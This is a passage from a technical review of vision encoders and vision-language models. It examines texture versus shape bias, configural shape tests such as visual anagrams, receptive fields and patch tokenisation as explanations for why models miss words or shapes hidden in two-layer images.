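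Twenty people took part. They saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from an alphabetical list of class names instead of icons. They could also click "not clear".

The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, so 100 means the change did not reduce accuracy. It includes two versions of ResNet-50, one with basic training and one with a modern training recipe. MobileNetV3 is a small network from 2019, and ConvNeXt V2 is a convolutional network from 2023.

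| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

Burgert and colleagues found that a basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when they reduced texture, and almost three quarters when they disrupted local shape. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. In the full set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, 88 percent lost more accuracy from the loss of local shape than from the loss of texture. With modern training, the same architecture kept 61.8 percent of its accuracy without local shape, so the architecture alone can't explain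 the basic model's heavy dependence on it.

The treatments behind these numbers differ in strength, which weakens the comparison. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18 percent of the shape. The two percentages come from different measures and aren't strictly comparable, but a larger drop after shuffling may partly reflect a harsher treatment. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

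The results also show a clear difference between networks and people. Reducing texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by 20.5 percent and people's by 2.1 percent. Geirhos and colleagues' claim was partly about this difference, which remains when the method changes, although it is much smaller for ConvNeXt V2, at 7.5 percent.

The 3 × 3 shuffle is not a demanding test of configural shape either. People kept 96.5 percent of their accuracy, presumably because a piece 75 pixels wide often contains a whole head or wheel. The result shows that viewers can recognise familiar photographs without the full arrangement, but it provides little evidence of how well they can use the arrangement when they need it.

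### Texture or local shape

The BagNet results and the shuffling results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. About a third of all possible positions for a 33-pixel square fall entirely inside a single piece when the pieces are 75 pixels wide, but fewer than 2 percent do when they are 37 pixels wide, as in the 6 × 6 grid. A network that used only 33-pixel squares would therefore lose some of its evidence in the coarse shuffle and nearly all of it in the fine one. The basic ResNet-50 scored 83.2 percent on the coarse shuffle and 27.6 percent on the fine one, as one would expect if it relied mostly on local evidence, whether contours or surface patterns.

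Part of the dispute is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, and they accept that it can contain small shapes, as the rows of bottles do. Burgert and colleagues define it as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape. A bottle neck's curve that a network responds to wherever it appears can therefore count as texture under the first definition but is local shape under the second.

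Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both tests in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They say that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture and still rely on ratios, but they mostly criticise the cue-conflict test. They asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in that test's images. The participants' agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Many of the textures are apparently hard for people to identify.

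Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the possible answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test can record its answer as "cat", because rabbit isn't among the 16 classes. They scored a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with and without this limit. With it, the networks matched the shape in 20 percent of images and the texture in 30 percent, on average. When any ImageNet category counted, the figures were 4 and 21 percent. Those averages correspond to shape shares of 40 and 16 percent, so the rule for counting answers can change the score as much as the choice of network does.

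Kim and colleagues' own test, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate pictures for shape and texture. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as the strawberry. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right label in the network's full ranking, so first place counts as 1 and hundredth place as 0.01. Scoring the cues separately avoids the problem in the worked example above, because a network that recognises neither cue gets two low scores.

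They measure texture preference by dividing the texture score by the sum of the texture and shape scores. ResNet-50 gets 0.49, almost exactly balanced, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This result agrees with Burgert and colleagues on texture. But the balance may partly reflect the choice of classes, which the researchers selected because people and models could recognise them, and it may not hold for classes such as cats and dogs. As a group, the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested still did better with texture, averaging 63 percent accuracy on the texture pictures and 46 percent on the shape pictures.

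### A direct test of arrangement

In Kim and colleagues' test, "shape" covers both the outline and distinctive parts within it, so a network could do well with local shape alone. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) designed a test that rules this out. They generated sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one order and a different object in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network can't tell them apart by texture or by the contours within each piece.

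A model's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs for which it names both objects correctly. With nine possible categories, random guessing succeeds on one pair in 81, or about 1.2 percent. BagNets scored near chance, which suggests that the joins between pieces aren't enough to identify the objects.

Doshi and colleagues then compared this score with shape share. Training on stylised images or against adversarial noise raised the shape share of convolutional networks considerably but barely changed their configural scores. Across all 86 models in the study, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so either one accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. Some transformers came close to human scores, so not all vision encoders are weak at configural shape.

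For two-layer images, the arrangement of parts matters more than the dispute over texture. A network that relies on surface patterns will find fabric and brickwork in the OBEY picture, and one that relies on local contours will find sleeves and window frames. Both sets of features support the label "street". A two-layer image may be harder than the silhouettes that VGG-19 sometimes recognised. A silhouette's whole edge belongs to the object the network has to name, while most of the sharp edges in the OBEY picture belong to the surface scene. The letters are areas of light and shade that extend across many of those edges, so a small region contains little evidence of them.

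## Transformers and encoders trained on captions

The convolutional networks in the original texture experiments were trained on about a million labelled photographs. Many newer encoders are transformers trained on captions, and they classify the same cue-conflict images by shape much more often. They are therefore useful for checking the texture explanation. If texture bias keeps a model from detecting the word OBEY in a street scene, encoders with less of that bias should detect it more often.

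### Vision transformers

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reported a higher shape share for a vision transformer than for convolutional networks. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) found that DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, had a higher shape share than ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 23 million, when both were trained on ImageNet. The architecture may not be the whole reason, because developers usually alter the training photographs more heavily for transformers. A modern training recipe also changed how ResNet-50 coped with shuffled photographs in Burgert and colleagues' test.

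*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that larger transformers gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers.

Training on stylised photographs had raised ResNet-50's shape share to 81 percent. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S the same way, its shape share reached 93 percent, close to the 95.9 percent for people, but it recognised only 52.5 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

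To keep more of that accuracy, the researchers gave the transformer a second summary token and trained it to imitate a ResNet-50 that favours shape. This version of DeiT-S recognised 75.3 percent of ordinary photographs and had a shape share of 39 percent when read from its usual class token, compared with 67.7 percent and 47 percent when read from the new one. One encoder can therefore produce two summaries of the same image that favour shape to different degrees. A shape share describes only one way of reading an encoder, whose vectors may contain more than that reading shows.

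A transformer can also reach a high shape share without training on stylised photographs or captions. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) presented Google's ViT-22B, which has 21.7 billion parameters, over five times as many as the largest comparable vision transformer before it. It was trained on about 4 billion images with semi-automatic labels from 30,000 categories, and its shape share is 87 percent. Because the model and its training set were both unusually large, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

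### What captions change

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of encoders on the 1,200 images whose shape and texture cues conflict. For the caption-trained encoders, they took the answer to be whichever of the 16 class names was closest to the image's embedding. The table gives shape shares as percentages. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, give the percentages of all images for which the answer matched the shape or the texture.

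| Encoder | Parameters (approx.) | Training | Shape share | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23 million | ImageNet labels | 22.3 | 15 | 52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | Labels of a larger ImageNet collection | 45.4 | 29 | 35 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 38 million | 400 million captioned images | 20.8 | 15 | 57 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 300 million | 400 million captioned images | 59.8 | 50 | 34 |
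| CLIP ViT-L/14, retrained | 300 million | Captions, then ImageNet labels | 32.1 | 27 | 56 |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E | 5 billion | Captioned images | 62.5 | 54 | 32 |
| EVA-02-CLIP-8B | 8 billion | Captioned images | 56.6 | 50 | 38 |

In *FlexiViT* (2022), transformers with larger patches had higher shape shares mainly because they gave fewer correct texture answers. By contrast, CLIP's transformer gave over three times as many shape answers as ResNet-50, 50 percent compared with 15 percent.

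Training on captions doesn't by itself explain the higher shape share of CLIP's transformer. CLIP's ResNet-50 learned from the same captions, yet its shape share is slightly lower than that of the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Other convolutional networks can score higher. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, and found only a marginal gap between the caption-trained versions. CLIP's ResNet-50 may therefore score low more because of its older design than because of convolution in general.

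The preference for shape is also easy to reverse. After further training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP's transformer's shape answers fell from 50 to 27 percent and its texture answers rose from 34 to 56 percent, while it matched one of the two cues about as often as before. Larger models don't always favour shape more, since EVA-02-CLIP-8B favours it less than its 5-billion-parameter relative.

More recent work supports this, using different methods. In 2025, Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time and found that caption-trained models behaved most like humans. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to image classifiers' training shifted their cue-conflict answers towards shape. That experiment used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, so the effect may differ in size for large encoders.

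*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined the vectors inside recent transformers rather than their outputs. For most of the models, a probe that separated objects from their backgrounds still worked when textures were randomised. This held for encoders trained on labels, on captions and on images alone. The old description of vision encoders as mainly texture-driven therefore does not fit most of these models.

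### What the language model adds

Gavrikov and colleagues also tested VLMs from 2023 and early 2024, since replaced by later generations. They showed each model a cue-conflict image, asked which of the 16 classes described it best, and told it to answer with a letter. The 19 models that followed the instruction had an average shape share of just over 61 percent. GPT-4V had the lowest share, 47.9 percent, and a version of InstructBLIP had the highest, 73.8 percent. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1 percent. A larger language model did not consistently raise the share. LLaVA-NeXT's fell from 59.2 percent with 7 billion parameters to 56.0 percent with 34 billion.

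The VLMs in the paper mostly kept the shape preference of the encoders they were built on. When each of eleven VLMs was compared with its own encoder, five had a higher shape share and six had a lower one. The differences ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher, and only four were statistically significant. The paper describes VLMs as more inclined towards shape than a plain vision encoder, which is true in comparison with ResNet-50, but the comparisons with their own encoders give weaker evidence for it.

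Prompts can shift the preference between shape and texture, within limits. Asking for the "primary texture" in the image lowered the shape share, while asking for the "primary shape" often gave about the same result as a neutral question. The researchers also had a language model write prompts and improve them based on their scores. The most effective prompts moved the shape share of InternVL-Chat 1.1 as low as 49 percent and as high as 72 percent, and the model matched one of the two cues about as often as before. This range somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers chose the prompts on the same images they used to measure it. Instructions also had a limited effect on people. Participants whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape still had a shape share of about 70 percent.

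Changing the picture had a much greater effect than changing the question. InternVL-Chat 1.1 reached 91.7 percent when the researchers added noise that obscured the texture and fell to 6.1 percent when they cut the picture into small pieces and shuffled them.

In most VLMs of this kind, the encoder processes the image without access to the question, so the same image always yields the same vectors. When a new question makes the model switch from "cat" to "elephant", the vectors must have carried information about both. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder supplies both cues and the language model then drops one. In support, they report that LLaVA-NeXT 7B put nearly all its confidence in a single option, and that its two most likely answers were the shape and the texture for only 17.7 percent of images. But the question allowed only one answer, so high confidence in one option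 doesn't show what happened to the other cue.

Tu and colleagues' instruction to squint barely raised GPT-5.2's score on two-layer images. A question seems able to bring out the weaker cue in a cue-conflict image far more readily than it can bring out a hidden word, though the models and tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

### One outline or a whole scene

If an encoder always relied on shape rather than texture, its features would support the answer "cat" for a picture of a cat with elephant skin, because the only outline in the picture is the cat's.

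Given the OBEY picture, the same encoder could still support the answer "street". The people, coats, windows and kerb all have outlines, and together they form a recognisable place. Ignoring texture would not remove these outlines. The hidden word competes with these shapes, which are smaller and have sharper edges. A shape share does not measure which of two sets of shapes an encoder will favour.

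The standard test may not measure sensitivity to whole outlines very well. Kim and colleagues compared how well ImageNet-trained networks, including transformers, recognised shapes in cue-conflict images and in pure shape pictures of the same classes. Classes that were easy in the cue-conflict images tended to be easy as edge drawings, which keep local contours. Accuracy on silhouettes, which keep only the overall outline, did not follow the same pattern. A network could therefore get a high shape share by using local contours, and in a two-layer image most of those belong to the surface scene.

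The background also affects shape scores. Doshi and colleagues repeated the cue-conflict test with the misleading texture removed from the background, leaving it only on the object. The shape scores of their 86 models rose substantially, even though the outlines were the same. For ordinary networks, removing the background texture raised the score about as much as training on stylised photographs did. In a two-layer image, the competing material can't be removed this way, because the hidden layer is made of it.

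Another test set by Gavrikov and colleagues resembles the problem more closely. Its images are hybrids like those of Oliva and colleagues. Both photographs in each hybrid show recognisable objects, so shape alone doesn't determine the answer. Of the answers that matched either photograph, 52.4 percent from LLaVA-NeXT 7B and 34.5 percent from InternVL-Chat 1.1 matched the low-frequency one.

InternVL-Chat 1.1 missed the coarse picture more often than LLaVA-NeXT 7B, yet it favoured shape more strongly on the cue-conflict images, scoring 68.3 percent for shape against 59.2. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the result depends on where the researchers divided the frequencies. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat preferring shape and registering large-scale content as the same property.

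### The same pieces in a different order

The visual-anagram test of Doshi and colleagues measures sensitivity to arrangement more directly. Each pair of pictures uses the same 16 pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator made both pictures of each pair together so that every piece fitted both animals. The researchers produced 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal.

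People took the same test, seeing each picture for three quarters of a second, then half a second of visual noise, before choosing from nine icons. The best models came close to the human score. The table gives results for several types of model, with BagNet-33, the version limited to 33-pixel squares, as a control.

| Model | Training | Both animals right (%) | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
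| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 77.8 | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP g/14 | Captions | 77.8 | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 61.1 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6 | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7 | 12 |
| BagNet-33 | Labels | 5.5 | 4 |

SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are later relatives of CLIP, and DINOv2 is an encoder that Meta trained without labels or captions. These three families took the top places in the ranking. The most informative comparison is between SigLIP and the label-trained ViT-B/16, which are both transformers with the same basic size and patch size. They recognise ordinary ImageNet photographs about equally well (75.0 and 76.4 percent), but SigLIP got more than three times as many anagram pairs right. The transformer architecture lets an encoder combine distant parts of an image, but some training methods evidently produce encoders that do this much better than others.

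Small differences in the ranking mean little, because each model's score on the 72 pairs is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The researchers also had to get predictions from the encoders in different ways, matching SigLIP's embeddings with category names but using trained classifiers for DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP. The gap between SigLIP and the label-trained transformer is over 50 points, which is too large for either problem to explain.

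#### Inside the encoders

To find out how DINOv2 solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted its attention in one layer at a time. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. The researchers let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, or only to patches farther away. The class token could still attend to every patch.

Limiting attention to nearby patches changed the anagram score and the class token sharply, most of all when the limit applied to a middle layer, while limiting it to distant patches left both almost unchanged. The early and late layers depended less on long-range attention. Doshi and colleagues infer that DINOv2 processes patches fairly locally at first, reinterprets them in the middle layers using the rest of the picture, and then assembles the result.

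They call long-range attention necessary and sufficient for the score. This slightly overstates the result, because they restricted only one layer at a time and the others could still pass on local information. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Its anagram score had little room to fall, so the smaller change in its class token is better evidence of a real difference.

A second analysis also covered models without attention. The researchers compared embeddings, layer by layer, for 60 pairs of pictures of each of three types: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming the same animal, and different pieces forming different animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar embeddings. Just past the middle layer, showing the same animal began to increase similarity. By the last layers, sharing pieces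 no longer affected similarity, but showing the same animal still did.

ResNet-50 never made this change. Even in its last layer, it represented pictures with the same pieces as more alike than pictures of the same animal. Across all the models, the anagram score correlated positively with the animal's influence on the final embedding (0.80) and negatively with the pieces' influence (−0.70).

These results show that the best encoders can combine parts across a large area, so an inability to do this does not explain their failure. Two strokes of a large hidden letter may be many patches apart, and DINOv2's middle layers draw on patches at such distances. The label-trained ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are much weaker at this and might fail for that reason alone.

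Unlike two-layer images, each anagram has only one whole to find, a single painted animal on a grey background. In the OBEY picture, both the street and the word are arrangements of parts. An encoder that is good at combining parts might combine them into the street, and its last layers might then lose the pattern of light and shade that forms the letters, just as EVA-CLIP's last layers lose information about the individual pieces. This is a guess, because Doshi and colleagues did not test two-layer images.

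### Testing the texture explanation

If texture bias causes the failure, encoders with higher shape shares should detect more hidden content, and training that raises an encoder's shape share should raise its detection rate. If configural shape matters more, detection should follow the anagram score instead. It might follow neither score if the main problem is competition from the surface scene. A direct test would compare many encoders on the same two-layer images, read every encoder's output in the same way, and check that each could recognise the hidden content in plain view.

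Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) provide relevant evidence in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, though they compare whole VLMs, not encoders. Their benchmark, IllusionBench, has more than 32,000 images in which the elements of a scene, such as a medieval village, form an object, a brand's logo or an icon. They made it partly because cue-conflict images lack coherent scenes. They kept only shapes that the models could recognise in plain black and white, and told the models which answers were possible. Naming the scene didn't count against a model, because they could ask about the shape separately and gave credit whenever the right name appeared in the reply.

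Most of the fourteen models, which included GPT-4o and other systems of that generation, named the hidden shape in 10 to 30 percent of images. Guessing would give about 17 percent in the part of the benchmark with six categories, so some of these scores show little or no detection. All fourteen scored above 30 percent on the older stylised images, which have a shape and a misleading texture but no scene. Nearly all were better at naming the scene than the hidden shape. Sixty people who labelled samples of the images got about 96 percent right. They had seen worked examples first, so their score shows that the shapes are visible but isn't a fair comparison with the models.

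Gavrikov and colleagues also tested several of these VLMs, and found shape shares between 59 and 74 percent for versions of LLaVA-1.5, MoE-LLaVA and InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP had the highest shape share of all, and it takes its image vectors from an EVA-CLIP encoder, the family that tied for the best anagram score in the table above. Favouring shape over texture evidently doesn't guarantee that a VLM will find a shape in a scene, but the results don't rule out that a higher shape share helps somewhat while other obstacles keep detection low.

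Rostamkhani and colleagues' results are another reason for doubt. LLaVA-1.5 identified far fewer hidden animals than a version of CLIP that differs from its own encoder. Yet on cue-conflict images, the shape shares of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and its own CLIP encoder differ by only 1.5 points. If a VLM loses hidden shapes that its encoder has registered, its detection rate is weak evidence of whether the encoder prefers shape or texture.

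## Patches, receptive fields and spatial frequency

Shape shares and anagram scores compare encoders by their answers. Tracing the arithmetic inside an encoder shows what happens to a large, faint shape and to a small, sharp detail. In the OBEY picture, a letter might darken a coat gradually over 30 pixels, while a button on the same coat goes from light to dark between one pixel and the next.

### Why the centre dominates in a convolutional network

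The theoretical receptive field of a position in a convolutional network is the part of the image that can affect its value. Each layer of 3 × 3 filters widens this field by two pixels, so 20 such layers give a square 41 pixels wide. The field widens much faster with layers that shrink the grid.

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the influence of each pixel in the field by ∂y/∂x, the change in the position's value y for a small change in an input pixel x. The effective receptive field, the region where this influence is more than negligible, is much smaller than the theoretical one.

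A pixel influences the output through paths across the layers, and pixels near the centre of the receptive field have more of these paths. With three layers of 3 × 3 filters, the theoretical receptive field is seven pixels wide. Along one row, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has 49 times as much influence as a corner pixel.

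As layers accumulate, these counts approach a bell curve. For n layers of filters k pixels wide with equal weights, its standard deviation is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters, σ is about 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95 percent of the influence along a row comes from the central 15 of the 41 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical field grows to 161 pixels, but the central region only doubles to about 29.

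The formula assumes equal weights, and training can change the size of the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label every part of a street scene. Each position in its last layer had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 afterwards, still under a third of the theoretical width.

In a 224-pixel image, a hidden letter half as wide as the picture would fit inside a 150-pixel field, although its outer strokes would have less influence than its middle. A word spanning the whole picture would not fit. The 150-pixel figure comes from one particular network, and ResNet-50's field may differ. ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions of its last grid, so every part of the picture affects the embedding. But averaging adds no information about how distant parts are arranged beyond what the individual positions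 already captured. BagNets have the same weakness in an extreme form, since their fields end abruptly at 33 pixels or fewer.

The early filters also respond more strongly to the button's edge than to the letter's. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes most early filters in convolutional networks as oriented band-pass filters, which respond to a middle range of frequencies in one direction. Suppose brightness changes by 60 steps out of 255 at both edges, but over one pixel at the button's edge and over 30 pixels at the letter's. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour gives 60 at the button and only 2 at the letter. Later layers can amplify a weak response, so the letter isn't necessarily lost.

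### What a patch keeps

A vision transformer begins differently. It turns each patch into a token with a single linear step, the patch projection:

z = Wx + b

Here x lists the patch's pixel values, W is the learned matrix, b is a learned vector of constants and z is the token, before the model adds the position vector. If a hidden letter darkens every pixel of the patch by c, the token becomes

W(x − c·1) + b = z − c·W1

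where 1 is a vector of ones. The token therefore moves by the same amount in the same direction whether the patch shows cloth or brick. Only a matrix for which W1 is zero would miss the change, and a single row of W with every entry equal to 1/768 would record the mean brightness of a 16-pixel patch exactly.

The projection can usually preserve much more than a patch's mean brightness. A base-size transformer with 16-pixel patches turns each patch's 768 pixel values into 768 numbers, and CLIP's ViT-L/14 turns 588 into 1,024, so neither has to discard anything at this step. CLIP's ViT-B/32 has to compress 3,072 values into 768, but the mean brightness needs only one of them.

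The mean brightnesses of the 196 patches form a 14 × 14 thumbnail of the picture. Hidden words become easier to see when a picture is shrunk, so cutting it into patches doesn't necessarily erase them. Later layers still have to detect the letters from the pattern across the tokens.

In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) trained linear probes at several depths of CLIP and DINOv2 to predict how much of a photograph's energy lay in each of twelve spatial frequency bands. They used 10,000 photographs. Just after the patch projection, the correlation between predicted and true values averaged 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and the photographs, and was highest for the lowest frequencies. The average was 0.71 to 0.76 halfway through the network and had fallen by 17 to 27 percent by the last layer.

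Kitessa and Zhao take the first result as consistent with patch embeddings acting as a low-pass filter. This is hard to judge because they averaged each image's tokens before probing. The average of Wx + b over all patches equals the projection of the average patch, so averaging removed the arrangement of the patches. The higher scores in the middle layers are better evidence that transformers combine patches into richer representations. But these probes predict amounts of energy, which could be almost the same in two pictures that hide different letters of similar stroke width.

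Which vector later stages use may also matter. On ImageNet photographs, DINOv2's class token gave a mean correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.60 for the average of its final patch vectors, and the drop was largest at low to middle frequencies. CLIP's final projection into its shared image-text space made almost no difference.

### How attention could join the patches

Some attention heads could help connect the parts of a hidden letter. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes two heads in a transformer with 32-pixel patches. One matched black-and-white patches by brightness, and the other separated striped patches by the frequency and angle of their stripes.

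The first head could link the dark patches of a letter, and the second could link areas that differ in texture. Grouping similar patches is only a first step towards reading the letter they form.

Relating distant patches may help a model little in ordinary classification. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, limited each patch's attention to its neighbours while training on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs. A model with attention limited to a 5 × 5 neighbourhood classified more accurately than one with attention across the whole 8 × 8 grid. DINOv2, by contrast, relied on distant patches in Doshi and colleagues' anagram test, so the value of long-range links depends on the training and the task.

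Encoder size may also matter. In *NaViL* (2025), image tokens in the language model's first layer attended mostly to their neighbours when the encoder had 150 million parameters, and more widely when it had 1.2 billion. This evidence comes from attention maps, which don't show whether the model recognised large shapes any better.

### A letter measured in patches

The number of patches a model has to join depends on how it resizes the picture. For example, a picture 1,000 pixels wide might contain a hidden letter 500 pixels wide, drawn in 80-pixel strokes. An encoder with 16-pixel patches might shrink the picture to 224 pixels wide or process it at its original resolution.

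| | Resized to 224 pixels | Native resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Patches across the picture | 14 | about 62 |
| Patches across the letter | 7 | about 31 |
| Patches across a stroke | 1.1 | 5 |
| Patches in the letter's square | 49 | about 980 |

After resizing, the letter is about as coarse as one on an old dot-matrix display with five by seven dots per letter. That is enough detail for an E but not for a Chinese character with 13 strokes. The position of the strokes also matters. A stroke is now 18 pixels wide, so it can cover one column of patches completely or about half of each of two neighboring columns. In the second case, it changes each column's mean brightness half as much. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) lists shifting patch boundaries among the reasons VLMs fail on high-resolution images.

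At native resolution, the stroke's position matters less, but the patches in the middle of a stroke contain no edge of the letter, only cloth or brick that is slightly darker than elsewhere. The model has to connect about 980 patches to recover the letter. Schild and de Melo also found that attention becomes diluted as the number of tokens grows.

The resized column describes many classifiers and the original CLIP, while newer VLMs are closer to the other column. According to *Know When to Zoom* (2026), newer Claude models shrink a picture only if its long side exceeds 2,576 pixels, and GPT-6 Astra keeps the full image by default. Gemini limits each image to between 280 and 2,240 tokens, depending on a setting. If those tokens form a square grid, the letter spans between 8 and 24 of them. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's Muse Glimmer cuts the picture into 14-pixel patches at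 native resolution, then merges each block of four into one token. The letter spans about 36 patches in its encoder and 18 tokens in its language model.

Finer grids help models with tasks that depend on detail. When *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) limited images to about 729 tokens, scores on such tasks fell. In *Know When to Zoom*, cutting large photographs into as many as nine tiles raised Claude and Gemini models' accuracy on questions about small objects by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. But finer grids and tiling also spread a large hidden letter over more tokens.

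### Could patch counts explain the size effect?

In IlluChar's noise images, most models missed large characters more often than small ones, perhaps because they can read a character that spans a few tokens but fail to assemble one that spans many. Tu and colleagues report that each additional 1,000-pixel image adds 963 tokens to Qwen3-VL-8B's input, which is close to a 31 × 31 grid with each token covering about 32 pixels. A digit 125 pixels wide then spans about four tokens, while a character in the large group spans at least 18.

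Changing an image's size affects what models read. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on large patterns built from typed characters. When the characters formed poems, GPT-4o recognised the pattern's negative sentiment 0 percent of the time at 1,200 × 600 pixels and 90 percent of the time at 400 × 200. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) asked newer models about the typography of document images. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse on both enlarged and reduced copies than on the originals. One possible cause is that resizing an image changes what a fixed-size patch contains, as *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) points out, so the patches may no longer resemble those in training.

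The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. GLM-4.5V read nearly all the large characters on plain white, where they span just as many tokens. GPT-4o scored 95 percent at 1,200 × 600 pixels when simple characters formed the pattern, so the poems' readable text probably interfered. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 50 percent on the typography questions at every size from a quarter to twice the original, yet size strongly affected its results on IlluChar's noise images.

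A more plausible hypothesis is that encoders miss hidden content because they have to join many tokens, each with strong local detail. IlluChar can't test this properly because its size groups also differ in content. Shrinking a picture doesn't separate the two causes either, because it reduces the number of tokens and removes fine detail at the same time. A better experiment would keep the picture the same and vary only the patch size.

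### Smoothing tokens is different from smoothing pixels

Attention averages the values of many tokens, so it should smooth them. Park and Kim checked this by measuring the spatial frequencies in a network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Attention almost always reduced the high frequencies, except in the early layers, where it increased them. Convolutions increased them, as did the small networks that process each token separately between attention steps. Park and Kim therefore describe attention as a low-pass filter and convolution as a high-pass filter.

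Adding noise to the input images one frequency band at a time showed that high-frequency noise harmed ResNet more, while low-frequency noise harmed the vision transformer more. Similarly, in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), a transformer beat ResNet on images reduced to their low frequencies but did worse on the high frequencies. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that convolutional networks depended more on high frequencies.

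*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) presents a theory that attention inevitably dilutes high frequencies as a transformer gets deeper, and that the other components only slow this down. Park and Kim's measurements suggest, however, that some steps in trained networks restore what attention removes.

Even if attention is a low-pass filter, a transformer would not necessarily miss the buttons and see the hidden word, because the filter acts on differences between tokens and most fine detail is inside them. A grid of 14 × 14 tokens can carry at most seven cycles per image in each direction, because each cycle needs at least two tokens. The weave of a tweed jacket, at hundreds of cycles per image, is too fine to appear as a difference between tokens, so the encoder can register it only in the numbers within each token.

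Suppose each token had only two numbers, one for the strength of the weave and one for brightness. A patch inside a hidden letter might be (1.0, 0.2) and its neighbour outside (1.0, 0.8). Averaging the two gives (1.0, 0.5), which preserves the strength of the weave but loses the difference in brightness that marked the letter's edge.

Smoothing across tokens might therefore damage a hidden letter more than it damages the texture. In the resized example, the strokes are 1.1 patches wide, close to the finest pattern the grid can represent. At native resolution they are five patches wide and should survive smoothing better, although the model then has more patches to join. This prediction comes from the geometry, and Park and Kim did not test it on two-layer images.

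Work on vision-language models shows that differences between neighbouring tokens matter for reading. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) removed only the highest frequencies from the grid of image tokens inside the language model, and performance fell more on text and charts than on general questions. *Fourier Compressor* (2025) keeps only the grid's low frequencies to save computation, on the grounds that they carry an image's global structure. This may preserve the overall look of a street but blur a letter whose strokes are one or two tokens wide.

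### The frequencies that people and networks use

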